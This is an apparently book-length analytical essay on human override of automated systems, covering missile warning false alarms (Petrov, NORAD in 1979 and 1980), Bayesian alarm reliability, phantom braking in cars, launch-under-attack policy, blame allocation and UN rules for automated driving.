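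Aegis is his clearest example. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at its contractor RCA, had served on warships in Vietnam and wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left this out, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and work out the change themselves, sometimes during a battle. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official investigation of the shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

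Training exercises before the war had also shown that Patriot had trouble identifying friendly aircraft. Tests had shown that it could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody fixed this or covered it in the operators' training. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, said of an early Patriot control panel that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory set out to study how alert the operators were, but its researchers ended up warning against blaming the operators too much.

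Ding contrasts his explanation with two older theories. According to normal accident theory, accidents are inevitable in systems whose many parts affect one another quickly. According to high-reliability theory, a well-run organisation with experienced operators can prevent most of them. The ghost tracks fit the first theory, because they came from an interaction that would have been hard to predict. Patriot's identification trouble fits Ding's explanation better, because people knew about it and didn't fix it. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended giving Patriot operators more control. Ding replies that even experienced operators would have had very little time or information to overrule the computer.

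Ding convincingly explains why the operators' task was so hard, but less convincingly why a particular crew failed. Other ships used Aegis without shooting down an airliner, and the captain of the Sides judged the aircraft correctly. Ding also chose three accidents and one success, all American. The success was software for planning the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and made several repairs within 12 hours when it began to fail. This is useful evidence about software development, but planning flights leaves more time than deciding whether to fire a missile.

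### Stanislav Petrov

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow on the night of September 26, 1983. A satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The computer rated the warning highly reliable.

Petrov could ask the operators who watched the satellite images, and they saw no missile. But poor light near the line between day and night might have hidden a real launch. Ground radars offered an independent check, but they could not detect missiles until they rose over the horizon, many minutes after launch. His superiors needed a report sooner, so he had only a few minutes to decide what to tell them.

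Petrov's distrust of the machine helped prevent harm when he reported its alert as a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and that he didn't fully trust the new satellite system. He was an engineer who worked on its procedures and took the duty shift only occasionally, so he knew more about its faults than most officers would have. Radar later detected no missiles. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

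### When a human override works

People often correct machines successfully. Wang and Zhou estimate that when a car was closing on another, the driver resolved the conflict within five seconds of taking over in about three-quarters of cases. Most of these drivers could see the problem, and they only needed to slow down. Braking usually makes a car safer even if the driver has misjudged the danger.

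Extra time helps only if the person can use it to learn something. The Vincennes crew had about four times as long as the Patriot crew and still fired, while some Autopilot drivers did nothing about a hazard that was visible for ten seconds. Petrov had an advantage over both crews because he could doubt the warning without having to defend himself from an approaching aircraft or missile. He could also expect radar to confirm or refute the warning before any missiles landed. The best check uses information that doesn't come from the machine under suspicion, since a second screen with the same data would repeat the error.

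A person who is not busy operating the machine can also help correct it in time. On the Lion Air flight that survived an MCAS failure the day before the fatal crash, an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit reportedly suggested using the cut-off switches. He could watch what the aircraft was doing while the two pilots at the controls struggled with it. Few drivers have such an observer, and a military crew under attack may not be able to spare one.

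Petrov's success is only weak evidence that a person should stay in the nuclear decision, though it is often used as proof. He could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. He also admitted that he had not been certain. His reasoning would have led an officer to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at Moscow's leaders. Even if his decision alone prevented a war, one success in one attempt is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any success rate from 5% to 100%.

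## False warnings and the cost of stopping wrongly

Stanislav Petrov doubted the satellite warning of 1983 partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Another good reason for doubt was that nuclear attacks are extremely rare. When a danger is rare enough, even an accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms. Acting on its alarms can still be right if ignoring a real one would do much more harm than acting on a false one.

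### Why most alarms are false

US drivers have roughly one police-reported crash for every 500,000 miles they drive. A car's computer checks the road many times a second, so nearly all of its checks happen when nothing is wrong. Even a tiny error rate can therefore produce more false alarms than there are real emergencies.

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance p that an alarm is true. In Inagaki and Sheridan's notation, it is

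p = P("U"|U) × P(U) / [P("U"|U) × P(U) + P("U"|S) × P(S)].

The top line is the share of moments that bring a true alarm, and the bottom line is the share that bring any alarm.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 moments is dangerous, and the computer detects 99% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 safe moments. Ten million moments then divide as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
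| 100 dangerous moments | 99 | 1 |
| 9,999,900 safe moments | 1,000 | 9,998,900 |

About 9% of the alarms are true (99 of 1,099). Detecting every real danger would barely change this share, but cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to about 50%.

The computer in this example is right in 99.99% of all moments, so people can easily overrate it. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Prove It Before You Use It* that missile-warning software may likewise convince officers that it is more accurate than it is by correctly reporting "no attack" day after day. A program that could only report "no attack" would also have been right every day so far.

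For missiles, counting alarms per year is simpler. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, the system is certain to detect an attack, and one serious false alarm occurs each decade, a thousand years would bring, on average, one true alarm and 100 false ones. Only 1 alarm in 101, or about 1%, would be true. Nobody knows the real chance of an attack, but even if it were ten times as high as assumed here, only about 9% of alarms would be true.

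### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

A person or machine should intervene when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

Here p is the chance that the intervention is needed. The left side is the expected harm of doing nothing, and the right side is the expected harm of acting.

If the chance of a crash is 9%, braking is right when a crash would do more than about ten times the harm of a needless stop. Suppose it would do a hundred times the harm. If a needless stop counts as 1, the expected harm is 0.09 × 100 = 9 from doing nothing and 0.91 × 1 = 0.91 from braking. The car should brake, even though about ten out of eleven such stops will be needless.

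If a warning of nuclear attack had a 1% chance of being real, firing missiles in response would be right only if failing to fire at a real attacker did more than 99 times as much harm as firing at a country that had not attacked. A mistaken launch would probably start a nuclear war, and it is hard to think of a harm 99 times as great.

Now suppose the missiles are already in the air and can still be aborted. If there is a 1% chance that the attack was real, there is a 99% chance that the strike is a mistake. A miss now means letting a mistaken strike land, and a false alarm means destroying a justified one. Aborting is right unless destroying a justified strike would do more than 99 times as much harm as letting a mistaken one land. Evidence that is too weak to justify a launch therefore favours aborting one.

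The rule also allows precautions that do little harm if the warning is false. A 1% chance of a real attack may be enough to justify starting a bomber's engines, since this could save the aircraft.

In his thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, US Navy lieutenant Marsh (1985) describes the military's problem as a choice between these two errors and argues that lowering the chance of one must raise the chance of the other. That is true when officers only change how much evidence they demand, but better sensors can reduce both errors at once.

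### Cars that brake for nothing

Drivers call unwanted automatic braking "phantom braking". NHTSA has opened several investigations into it.

| Investigation | Cars at the start | Reports | Reports per 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, 2019 | 554,000 | 843 | 15 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2022 | 416,000 | 758 | 18 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2022 | 1.7 million | 278 | 1.6 |

The Nissan reports included 14 crashes and five injuries. Nissan had found that its cars could brake for railway crossings, bridges and low-hanging traffic lights. When NHTSA opened the Tesla investigation, it had 354 complaints and knew of no crashes. The number of complaints more than doubled within a few months. Six of the Honda complaints described collisions with minor injuries, and NHTSA later widened that investigation to nearly three million cars.

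These figures can't be used to rank the three makes. Publicity prompts people to complain, and many drivers who feel a brief jolt never report it. Some complaints may also describe braking that was justified. Honda suggested that some of its customers didn't understand the system's limits.

The figures also don't show how often a car brakes needlessly for each crash it prevents, which the rule for acting depends on. To measure that, researchers would have to record every activation over a known distance and check the video to see what was ahead. NHTSA was still asking for data on needless braking in November 2026.

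False warnings can also come from faults outside the sensors. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update disrupted communication between two onboard chips. The cars could then misjudge the speed of other vehicles, sound a false collision warning and brake. In 1980 a communication fault caused a far more alarming error in the US missile-warning system.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

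On November 9, 1979, US warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had fed its data into the live display at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. The warning satellites and radars detected no attack.

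The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says the simulation had entered the live system in a way nobody could explain, so it calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

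*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes another false alarm, which came at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980.

1. A display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines towards the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more.
2. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
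3. The display cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board.
4. The display then showed ICBMs. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's command centre received a separate indication of submarine missiles.
5. Officers at the command posts compared their information and agreed that it was false. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off anyway as part of the alert procedure.

The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's assessments to the other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the missile counts. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers couldn't see the error.

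The officers had good reasons to disbelieve the warning. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and command posts were seeing different numbers. On June 6 the error returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, adds that a software change meant to recognise the error did not immediately do so. It also mentions a six-second false warning on May 28 from the same component.

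NORAD then changed the format of its test messages and added a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" come close to starting a nuclear war. Their account supports this, since crews took only precautions and nobody prepared to fire missiles. But the false warnings of June 1980 were in some respects easy to recognize, because the data were erratic and no acute crisis made an attack seem likely. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have been more dangerous during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

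Even a precaution can be dangerous if the other country sees it. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers who saw signs of a US alert might start their own and set off a chain reaction. One official replied only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### What the official counts include

Some published counts of false alarms are much larger. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article opposing launch on warning, cites a count of 20,784 "false indications" of missile attack on the United States from 1977 through 1984. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives 1,152 "moderately serious false alarms" for the same years, or nearly three a week.

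Both numbers probably come from NORAD's records of conference calls. When a sensor detected something, duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, more senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but none had taken place by October 1980. Marsh obtained the yearly figures from NORAD.

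| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

The totals through 1983 suggest that most of the 20,784 "false indications" were routine conferences. Hart and Goldwater explain that routine conferences dealt with events other than threatening or ambiguous launches. Some followed a change in a sensor's position or settings. Calling them false warnings of attack is misleading. The 1,152 "moderately serious" alarms match the conferences on possible threats, which duty officers nearly always settled among themselves.

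Those conferences became about six times as common in six years, but Marsh doesn't think the system was getting worse. The sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. Most Soviet tests were easy to dismiss because the missiles were flying in a harmless direction. According to a 1980 background note released by the National Security Archive, a few lasted long enough, or looked unusual enough, for SAC to alert crews or start engines.

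Only two of the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater list for 1979 and the first half of 1980 followed equipment faults, the computer and communication failures of November 1979 and June 1980. In October 1979 a radar on the Oregon coast detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit, which was mistaken for a missile. In March 1980 the sensors correctly detected four missiles that a Soviet submarine had fired in training, one of which appeared to threaten an unusual area.

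Six such conferences in seven years is almost nine times the rate assumed in the missile example. At that rate, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year, the chance that a given conference concerned a real attack would have been about 0.1%.

### Odom's criticism

The radar error of October 1979 woke William Odom, the Army officer on Carter's White House staff, at four in the morning. Odom (1979) described the call to his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. One of three West Coast radars had reported that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, and NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system". Odom found it chilling to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

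The duty officer at the Pentagon considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. He decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. NORAD's "high confidence" meant that the radar was working properly, not that the object was a missile. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported an object with high confidence and tracked it accurately, but the object was space debris.

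Odom could have put Carter on the line immediately, but he pointed out that Carter would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made".

Five days later, in a White House memo catalogued as *Launch From Under Attack* (1979), Odom urged Brzezinski to have the launch-under-attack option removed from the war plan. He doubted that the warning system could show whether the ICBMs were under attack, and he argued that an enemy would probably attack and disable the system. He also saw no clear purpose for the option beyond provoking a major Soviet response. In his view, the option contradicted the official US policy of controlling escalation and could cause trouble if news of it leaked.

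The National Security Archive thinks the memo probably got no further than Brzezinski's desk. The November false alarm came a month later and seemed to prove Odom right about the computers. But the satellites and radars helped to expose the mistake, so the warning system as a whole was better than Odom implied in his memo.

### What a second sensor adds

The lack of confirmation from a second radar reassured the duty officer in October 1979, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a first alarm has a 1% chance of being true, and a second, independent sensor would confirm 99% of real attacks but only 1 in 1,000 false alarms. Confirmation then raises the chance of a real attack from 1% to about 91%. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

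US procedure relies on this effect. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars detect the missile, so a cloud that causes a false alarm in one should not cause one in the other. Marsh found that if a president fired on a single unconfirmed warning, an accidental war could come after an average of a year. She called this a lower limit, because the alarm would have to last long enough to convince the president. If the president waited for warnings from both types of sensor, an accidental war would require two false alarms that overlapped for at least three minutes and indicated roughly the same launch and landing sites.

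The chance of an overlap depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. If each system has one 30-minute false alarm a year, and the alarms are independent, they will overlap for three minutes about once in 10,000 years. If each has 125 five-minute false alarms a year, an overlap that long will happen about every eight years. This helps explain why Marsh was less worried than Linn Sennott and a colleague, who treated every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm.

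Requiring two kinds of evidence gives less protection against false warnings in a crisis. *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a tense period, intelligence would already count as one sign of attack, so a single sensor error could be enough to produce high confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

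A warning should be taken more seriously in a crisis, because an attack is more likely then, but it may still be false. Suppose a crisis raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, while false alarms stay at one a decade. A single alarm then has a 50% chance of being true, which is a good reason to look for more evidence but is far from high confidence.

### When a stopped car is in danger

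A needless stop on a quiet street delays the car by a few seconds. On a motorway, the harm depends mostly on the car behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 km/h, both can brake at 9 m/s², and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react.

| Gap between the cars | The first car brakes to a halt | The first driver cancels the braking after one second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second (30 metres) | The second car hits it with a speed difference of 49 km/h | The gap shrinks to 16.5 metres |
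| 2 seconds (60 metres) | The second car stops 15 metres short | The gap shrinks to 46.5 metres |

A quick override can therefore prevent a serious crash, as long as the driver behind is paying attention and has left some room.

On Thanksgiving Day in 2022, a Tesla on the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland changed lanes and slowed to about 20 mph (32 km/h), leaving the drivers behind it very little time to react. Eight cars piled up, and nine people suffered minor injuries. The Tesla's driver said that Full Self-Driving had been on, and Tesla's data showed that driver assistance had been active within 30 seconds of the crash.

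A car that stays where it stopped is also in danger. A team led by the injury researcher Rebecca Spicer estimated in 2021 that crashes involving disabled vehicles killed more than 500 people a year in the United States. A driverless car that stops in its lane because of a minor fault may create a larger risk than the one it avoids.

Designers can include the harm of a needless stop in the rule for acting. At p = 9%, a car should brake if a needless stop does 1% of the harm of a crash. If a lorry is so close behind that a needless stop would do half as much harm as a crash, the car should hold off full braking until it has better evidence. Meanwhile, it could brake lightly, which would also warn the lorry driver. A rear-facing radar could measure the distance to the lorry.

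### The cost of holding fire

Holding fire does no harm if a missile warning is false. Defenders of launch under attack say that holding fire during a real attack could mean losing most of the silo missiles, and that an enemy who expected to destroy them would have more reason to attack.

Harold Brown made this argument in 1970, before he became defence secretary. The National Security Archive quotes him as writing that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make a Soviet attack "relatively risky and unattractive". Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst, thought the Soviet Union could see that US missiles were able to launch in time, and that this alone might deter it. In 1975, researchers at RAND, a think tank that advised the Air Force, similarly wanted the United States to develop the ability, but they opposed announcing a policy of using it and thought the survival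 of the ICBMs should not depend on it.

This form of the argument requires only that the enemy be unsure. A president could keep the ability to launch on warning and privately intend never to use it. The danger is that the plans and training that make the threat believable also push the president towards carrying it out. General George Lee Butler, the first head of US Strategic Command, said planners could not be sure of destroying the required 80% of the enemy's nuclear forces if the president waited. According to the Arms Control Association, he said they had therefore built a process that strongly favoured launching before the first warhead arrived.

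The earlier assumptions show how much deterrence would be needed to justify the risk. If the chance of an attack without the policy is 1 in 1,000 a year, a policy that deterred every attack would prevent one war in 1,000 years. There would be 100 serious false alarms in the same period. If the president launched in response to more than one of them, the policy would cause more wars than it prevented. If the chance of an attack without the policy were ten times as high, the policy would break even at ten mistaken launches.

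Submarines greatly weaken the case for launching ICBMs on warning. In *The Author Responds*, the Princeton physicist von Hippel (2024) replies to the defence analyst Matthew Costlow that if the warheads at sea don't deter an enemy, launching on warning won't either. He thinks the Pentagon keeps the policy mainly to be sure of hitting every target on its list. Falcone and colleagues add that the United States could have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian first strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty.

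The US government accepts part of this reply. The Biden administration stated in its 2022 review of nuclear policy that the country can launch under attack but does not rely on doing so for a credible response. If so, failing to launch during a real attack would lose only what the destroyed silo missiles would have added to the retaliation. Even with a 91% chance that the attack is real, firing at once is wrong if that loss would do less than about a tenth as much harm as a mistaken launch.

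The reply would be much weaker if an enemy learned to find submarines or cut their communications. But launching on warning might also fail in the same emergency. A 1981 Pentagon study found that missiles might hit the US command system only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. The study judged the chance of reliably completing a launch under attack "extremely low".

### Winnefeld's "decide under attack"

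James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, thinks presidents have too few options when warned of a nuclear attack. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), he proposes also letting them order a retaliation that would begin after a few hours. Submarines, bombers that had taken off on the warning, and any surviving ICBMs would carry it out. The president could cancel or change the order before the retaliation began. If the attack killed the president, the retaliation would go ahead.

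| | Launch at once | Do nothing | Order a delayed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | The US retaliates | The US may fail to retaliate | The US retaliates hours later, even if the president is dead |
| The attack is false | The US starts a nuclear war | A close call | The president cancels the order |

Winnefeld sees one remaining way to start a war by mistake. After a false warning and a presidential order, the whole command system would have to fail in peacetime, or the president would have to become incapacitated with no successor available. If there were one serious false alarm a decade, the president ordered a delayed response to half of these alarms, and one cancellation in 10,000 failed, such a war would start about once in 200,000 years, assuming the events are independent. If presidents instead fired at once on one false alarm in 100, a war would start by mistake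 about once in 1,000 years.

The risk is that forces with a delayed order would attack if they heard nothing, whereas bombers under positive control turn back if the radio fails. The delayed order preserves the threat of retaliation after an attack on Washington, but it requires every submarine to be able to receive a cancellation within a few hours.

Some critics say that bombers already allow a delayed decision. Winnefeld replies that bombers make up a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and might not survive. Other critics say that a delayed response would make ICBMs unnecessary. Winnefeld would keep ICBMs as insurance against technical faults in the other weapons, and so that a president who was certain of an attack could still launch at once.

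Keeping that option leaves some of the pressure on the president, because advisers could still say that the missiles were about to be lost. Falcone and colleagues want to go further and replace launch under attack with Winnefeld's approach. This would remove more of the pressure, but the United States would have to accept openly that it might lose its silo missiles.

### Opponents who learn the rule

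People can trick cars into stopping. In 2020 Israeli researchers made a Tesla slow down by projecting an image of a person onto the road, and in 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. But ordinary road users don't study a car's software to exploit its stops, and steel plates and low bridges don't change when the software improves. Error rates measured on last year's roads are therefore a fair guide to next year's.

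A nuclear opponent can change every term in the calculation. The assumed 99% detection rate is unreliable if an attacker can choose the route, the timing and the weapons that the sensors handle worst. Falcone and colleagues expect a major nuclear power to hide real missiles from the warning system, which would leave the president less time. They think a terrorist group or a weaker state is more likely to fake an attack to provoke a war between others. The fake could imitate a launch on several sensors at once, so the second sensor would no longer provide independent evidence.

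The same attacker could defeat Winnefeld's safeguard by sending a false warning and then jamming the cancellation. Falcone and colleagues admit this weakness but reply that the attacker would have to block every means of communication for hours in a country that no warhead had hit.

An opponent can also use false alarms to make people ignore real ones. In the spring of 1973, Israel called up reserves after signs of an Egyptian attack, but no attack came. That autumn, Egypt disguised its preparations as an exercise. Israeli intelligence judged war unlikely until almost the last moment, and Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar worry about June 1980, when officers correctly recognised stray data. The senators wondered whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with the same data.

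Better software could make such deception harder. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Under the earlier assumptions, if the technology cut serious false alarms to one in a century, the chance that an alarm was true would rise from 1% to about 9%. That estimate applies to accidental errors, but an opponent who obtained the software could test fake attacks against it in private until one succeeded.

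## Who answers for the outcome and what the rules require

When a car or a weapon kills someone by mistake, a court or an investigator has to decide who was at fault. Billings argued that authority and responsibility should go together, but a design can separate them. If a person is blamed for the machine's decision, they are punished for something they could not have prevented. If nobody is blamed, the people who built and ordered the machine have less reason to prevent further deaths.

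In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not predict the attack, the officer who sent the weapon could not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concluded armies should not use such weapons. One reply is that the officer is responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable weapon. The gap in responsibility is smaller in civil law, because a court can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without finding any employee careless.

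### Whom people blame

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) reports a study of how people assign blame. Participants read short stories about a car that killed a pedestrian. In most of them, a human and a machine shared control of the car, one as the main driver and the other as a standby driver who could override the main one. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death.

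When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both drivers made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, includes average ratings from a study of 779 people for stories in which nobody swerved to save the pedestrian.

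| Main driver | Standby driver | Blame on the human | Blame on the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 76 | 36 |
| Human | Machine | 73 | 49 |
| Machine | Human | 70 | 60 |
| Machine | None | 33 | 76 |

Adding a human standby driver cut the machine's rating from 76 to 60, but sharing control with a machine barely changed the human's rating. The person in the fully automated car was rated 33 despite having no part in the driving.

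The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in the first two studies, and 11 points higher among 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles. In a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was only 2.6 points.

Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient on carmakers when the human driver and the automated car both err, and suggest that national safety rules may have to compensate for this leniency. They note that before the 1960s, US carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people in their cars because courts blamed bad driving. The 2025 Florida verdict, in which jurors put a third of the blame on Tesla, fits their prediction. However, those jurors heard more detailed evidence than the study's participants, who read a few lines.

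Awad and Levine also see a risk that drivers will learn to protect themselves from blame. A driver who expects people to blame the car for a wrong swerve might choose not to correct it.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

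One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission found that the accident would have been minor without human failures. But the control room had no direct display of the water level the operators needed, so they relied on the level in a tank that stayed full. The managers had also left a recurring filter problem unsolved for weeks.

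Certification rules can have the same effect. Elish explains that regulators treat an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is at fault under the rules.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame, because police found her phone had been streaming a television programme. But the engineers who turned off the braking had more power to prevent the death than she did, and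 none of them faced charges.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators could not have seen the error, and that investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became widely known. Operators may be most likely to be blamed when reporters want an explanation before investigators have one. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators are blamed.

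### Measuring what the person contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person adds to an outcome. In their example, a machine classifies each object it detects as a target or not, and a person then decides whether to fire. The person's share of the responsibility is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

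Z is the outcome (fire or don't fire), and Y is the machine's classification. The entropy H(Z) measures how unsure an observer is about whether the weapon will fire, and H(Z|Y) measures how unsure the observer still is after seeing the classification. The person's share ranges from 0, when the classification always predicts the outcome, to 1, when it doesn't help predict it at all.

For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Suppose the machine classifies 20% of objects as targets, and an air-defence crew must approve every shot but overrules the machine once in 1,000 times, whichever way it classifies the object. The weapon fires at 20.06% of objects, so H(Z) is 0.723 bits. The uncertainty left after seeing the classification is 0.0114 bits, so the crew's share is 0.0114 / 0.723, or 1.6%, although it makes the final decision on every shot. Overruling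 the machine once in 100 times would raise the share to 11%.

A crew can have a small share without being lazy. Douer and Meyer calculate what a perfectly rational operator would do and find that the operator's share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good. The operator should defer to such a machine unless he or she has independent information or judges the consequences of a mistake very differently. Douer and Meyer warn that keeping people in the loop merely to satisfy a rule could expose those people to unjustified legal liability.

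The formula measures influence but doesn't measure the quality of decisions, so a crew that tossed a coin for every shot would score 100%. It also averages over many decisions, so an officer like Petrov, who rejects one false warning in a career, would score close to zero even if that decision prevented a war.

### The rules for cars

The Geneva Convention of 1949 and the Vienna Convention of 1968 both require a moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it. The United States is party only to the Geneva Convention. An amendment to the Vienna Convention, in force since 2016, accepts assistance systems that meet UN vehicle regulations, as well as those the driver can override or switch off. The amendment largely resolves Inagaki's doubts about machines that brake or steer by themselves. It also allows a system to override the driver if a UN regulation covers it, as one now does for pedal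 errors. Since July 2022, the convention has also allowed an automated driving system that meets a country's own rules to take the driver's place, but only in that country.

The UN has separate regulations for systems that a driver must supervise and systems that drive by themselves for a while. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) covers driver control assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver remains responsible throughout. The car must check that the driver is paying attention, give increasingly urgent warnings if not, and stop if the driver doesn't respond. The car doesn't have to give the driver a minimum time to correct its mistakes.

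UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system that can drive on motorways at up to 130 km/h. When the car signals the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop, although it can begin at once after a severe failure. It must keep driving safely while it waits. In the earlier example of older drivers who had been reading, about 1.2% would need longer than ten seconds. The driver can take over by steering or braking, but the car may suppress an input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision.

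In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs identifies as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, monitor its performance on the road and fit a recorder for safety data. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that approval depends more on the manufacturer's evidence and later monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

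*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the rules for handovers. If the system relies on a person to take over, it must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If the person doesn't respond, the car must reach a safe state by itself. GlobalAutoRegs reports that ETSC, Britain and the Netherlands have proposed guidance under which the car would continuously show the person enough information to take over, for example through coloured lighting.

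The global rules exclude assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, so they don't cover drivers who supervise systems like Autopilot. They also don't automatically become law everywhere. Under the 1998 agreement that the United States has joined, each country decides whether to adopt a global regulation and must explain in writing if it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

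Liability for a failed handover depends on national law. In Germany, a driver using a Level 3 system may look away from the road but must take over without delay when the car signals for it, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving. The vehicle's keeper is liable to victims regardless of fault, while the driver can avoid liability by proving he or she was not at fault.

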